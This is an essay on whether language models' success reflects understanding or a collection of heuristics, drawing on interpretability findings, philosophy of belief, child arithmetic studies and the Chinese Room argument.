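Skeptics think that a large enough stock of heuristics explains the models' success. They argue that researchers keep finding mechanisms nobody would credit with understanding, such as a rule about last digits or a list of related words, and that a large model has room for a vast number of them. If together they account for the model's answers, calling the result "understanding" adds nothing to the explanation. The argument would also explain some strange gaps in ability, since performance would depend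 on how well a model's heuristics happened to cover each subject. Kelly and colleagues note, for example, that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the mathematics of fluids, while leading models still fail tasks that most people find simple.

An unlimited stock of heuristics can explain any result, because any success can be credited to the right heuristic and any failure to its absence. To make the claim testable, skeptics have to identify the heuristics and predict the errors, as Nikankin and colleagues began to do for arithmetic. Researchers who have looked have sometimes found something other than heuristics. For example, a stock of heuristics for ordinary move sequences wouldn't explain why Othello-GPT chooses legal moves after someone edits its internal representation of the board into an impossible position.

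Even when heuristics explain an answer, how they are connected matters. The skeptic's argument is much weaker against local rules that share a representation, as Othello-GPT's do, than against a thousand rules that each map an input directly to an answer.

### Whether understanding has to be uniform

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address a similar question about belief. They propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, and coherent, so that logically related sentences get compatible verdicts. It should also be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to determine what to write. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

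Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities or about numbers. A model would fail this requirement if one direction in its activations marked true statements about cities and the opposite direction marked true statements about numbers, even if a probe could perfectly identify the true statements within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence that real models fall short. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal had beliefs in some sense, but no single belief representation.

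Understanding a subject doesn't seem to require a system to work the same way in every subject. Truth is the same property in every subject, so it is reasonable to look for one representation of it, but the connections that make up understanding vary. How discs trap each other in Othello has very little to do with how remainders work in arithmetic, and a person can understand one without the other.

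Uniformity within a subject matters more. Someone who used one method to add numbers below 50 and an unrelated one for larger numbers might get every answer right, but she would miss that both methods do the same thing. That is a gap in her understanding of addition, but not a good reason to say she has none.

Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly for practical reasons. If a model represents truth uniformly, researchers can train a probe on questions they can answer and use it to read the model's beliefs on questions they can't. They also accept that better tools might reveal uniformity that current ones miss. For example, probes work better at later layers for more complex sentences, so a method that predicted the right layer for each sentence might work across many subjects, although a probe at any single layer would not. Uniformity therefore matters more for checking a model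 than for deciding whether it understands.

Understanding more plausibly requires coherence. If a model accepts that the cup is to the right of the dog but denies that the dog is to the left of the cup, it is missing a connection between the two sentences, and understanding consists in grasping such connections. Different mechanisms can meet this requirement as long as their results agree, which they don't when a model defines a concept correctly but can't apply it.

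### People also mix strategies

People also mix strategies, so if mixing ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand much either. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that young children add in several ways. A child might remember the answer to 2 + 2, count up from 6 to solve 6 + 3, and count everything on her fingers for another problem. She might use different methods for the same problem on different days. When researchers averaged children's response times, the results seemed to fit a single counting method, which the children used only some of the time. A model's average score could hide a mixture of mechanisms in the same way.

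Freeborn agrees that much human understanding is probably piecemeal. People walk, catch balls and learn languages without deriving what they do from a few explicit principles. So having a mixture of mechanisms can't by itself mean that a system lacks understanding, unless we are willing to say that people don't understand these things.

Children usually settle on one method for a given problem, and a child who is unsure of a remembered answer can count instead. A language model, however, adds the outputs of several mechanisms in a single pass, so a bad mechanism can spoil the result of a good one. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but they think people are better able than models to override them.

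Dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slower, deliberate ones, helps test this reply. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people first answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total \$1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Someone who says 10 cents and then corrects herself clearly understands the arithmetic. Her understanding was overridden at first, like the general rule for 1900, but it determined her answer when she took more time.

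More time also helps models, but more on some tasks than others. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon with low and high reasoning effort. The share of question families it got completely right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A person who reads a puzzle carelessly can reread it, but extra reasoning evidently helps a model much less when it has misperceived a picture. The improvement on symbolic tasks is consistent with the model having a better method that it often fails to use in quick answers. It could also come from a method that exists only when the model writes out its steps.

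The philosopher Edouard Machery takes heterogeneity in people much further, arguing that a person has several kinds of mental structure for the same category. For dogs, she might have a summary of their typical features, memories of particular dogs, and a rough theory of what makes an animal a dog. He thinks these structures have so little in common that psychologists should stop treating concepts as a single kind of thing. His view makes the comparison with people less helpful to anyone who wants to credit models with understanding. If Machery is right, we might need a more specific word than "understanding" for both people and machines.

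### When the whole understands and the parts don't

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to produce sensible replies. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the man runs one without understanding Chinese. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

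The systems reply is right that a system doesn't necessarily lack understanding just because its parts do. No single neuron in a person's brain understands English, but the person does. Similarly, even if none of a language model's heuristics understands anything, it doesn't follow that the model understands nothing. Chen and colleagues also allow that a distributed system, such as a scientific community, could understand something that none of its members does. They add that some AI products that look like one model send different queries to different models, so the mixture can extend beyond a single network.

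But the reply gives no positive reason to think that a particular whole understands. Blockhead is a whole system too, and treating its table and search program as one thing doesn't make it intelligent. A defender of the reply needs to say what the parts achieve together. Kim argues that the Chinese Room persuades people largely because they imagine a fixed rulebook in which the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation to each other. Trained networks do represent such relations. Kim concludes only that intuitions about the rulebook no longer settle whether these networks understand.

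The leap-year model shows that a whole system can also do worse than one of its parts. It contains a mechanism that would classify 1900 correctly, but the model still gets that year wrong. Anyone who credits the whole system with what its parts achieve together must also count the errors caused by how they combine.

A more specific version of the systems reply is that many heuristics can amount to one algorithm at a higher level of description. Claude's method for 36 + 59 is a good test of this. In simplified form, it combines an estimate of 92 with a last digit of 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number ending in 5 must be the correct sum. Together, the two heuristics are a correct algorithm for addition whenever the estimate is that close.

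This kind of description can become too easy to give at a high enough level. A complete table of sums also "adds", because it gives the same answers as addition. To show that heuristics form an algorithm, a description has to include the intermediate steps, and interventions on those steps should have the effects it predicts. Interventions on Claude's addition partly had the predicted effects, since disrupting the last digit left the estimate mostly intact.

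The description should also predict where the method stops working. The estimate of 92 is about 3% too low. With the same relative error, the estimate for 360 + 590 would be 920, which already ends in 0, so the method would give 920 instead of 950. At that error rate, the method is reliable only for sums up to about 158, so the same two mechanisms would be an exact algorithm for small sums and an unreliable heuristic for large ones.
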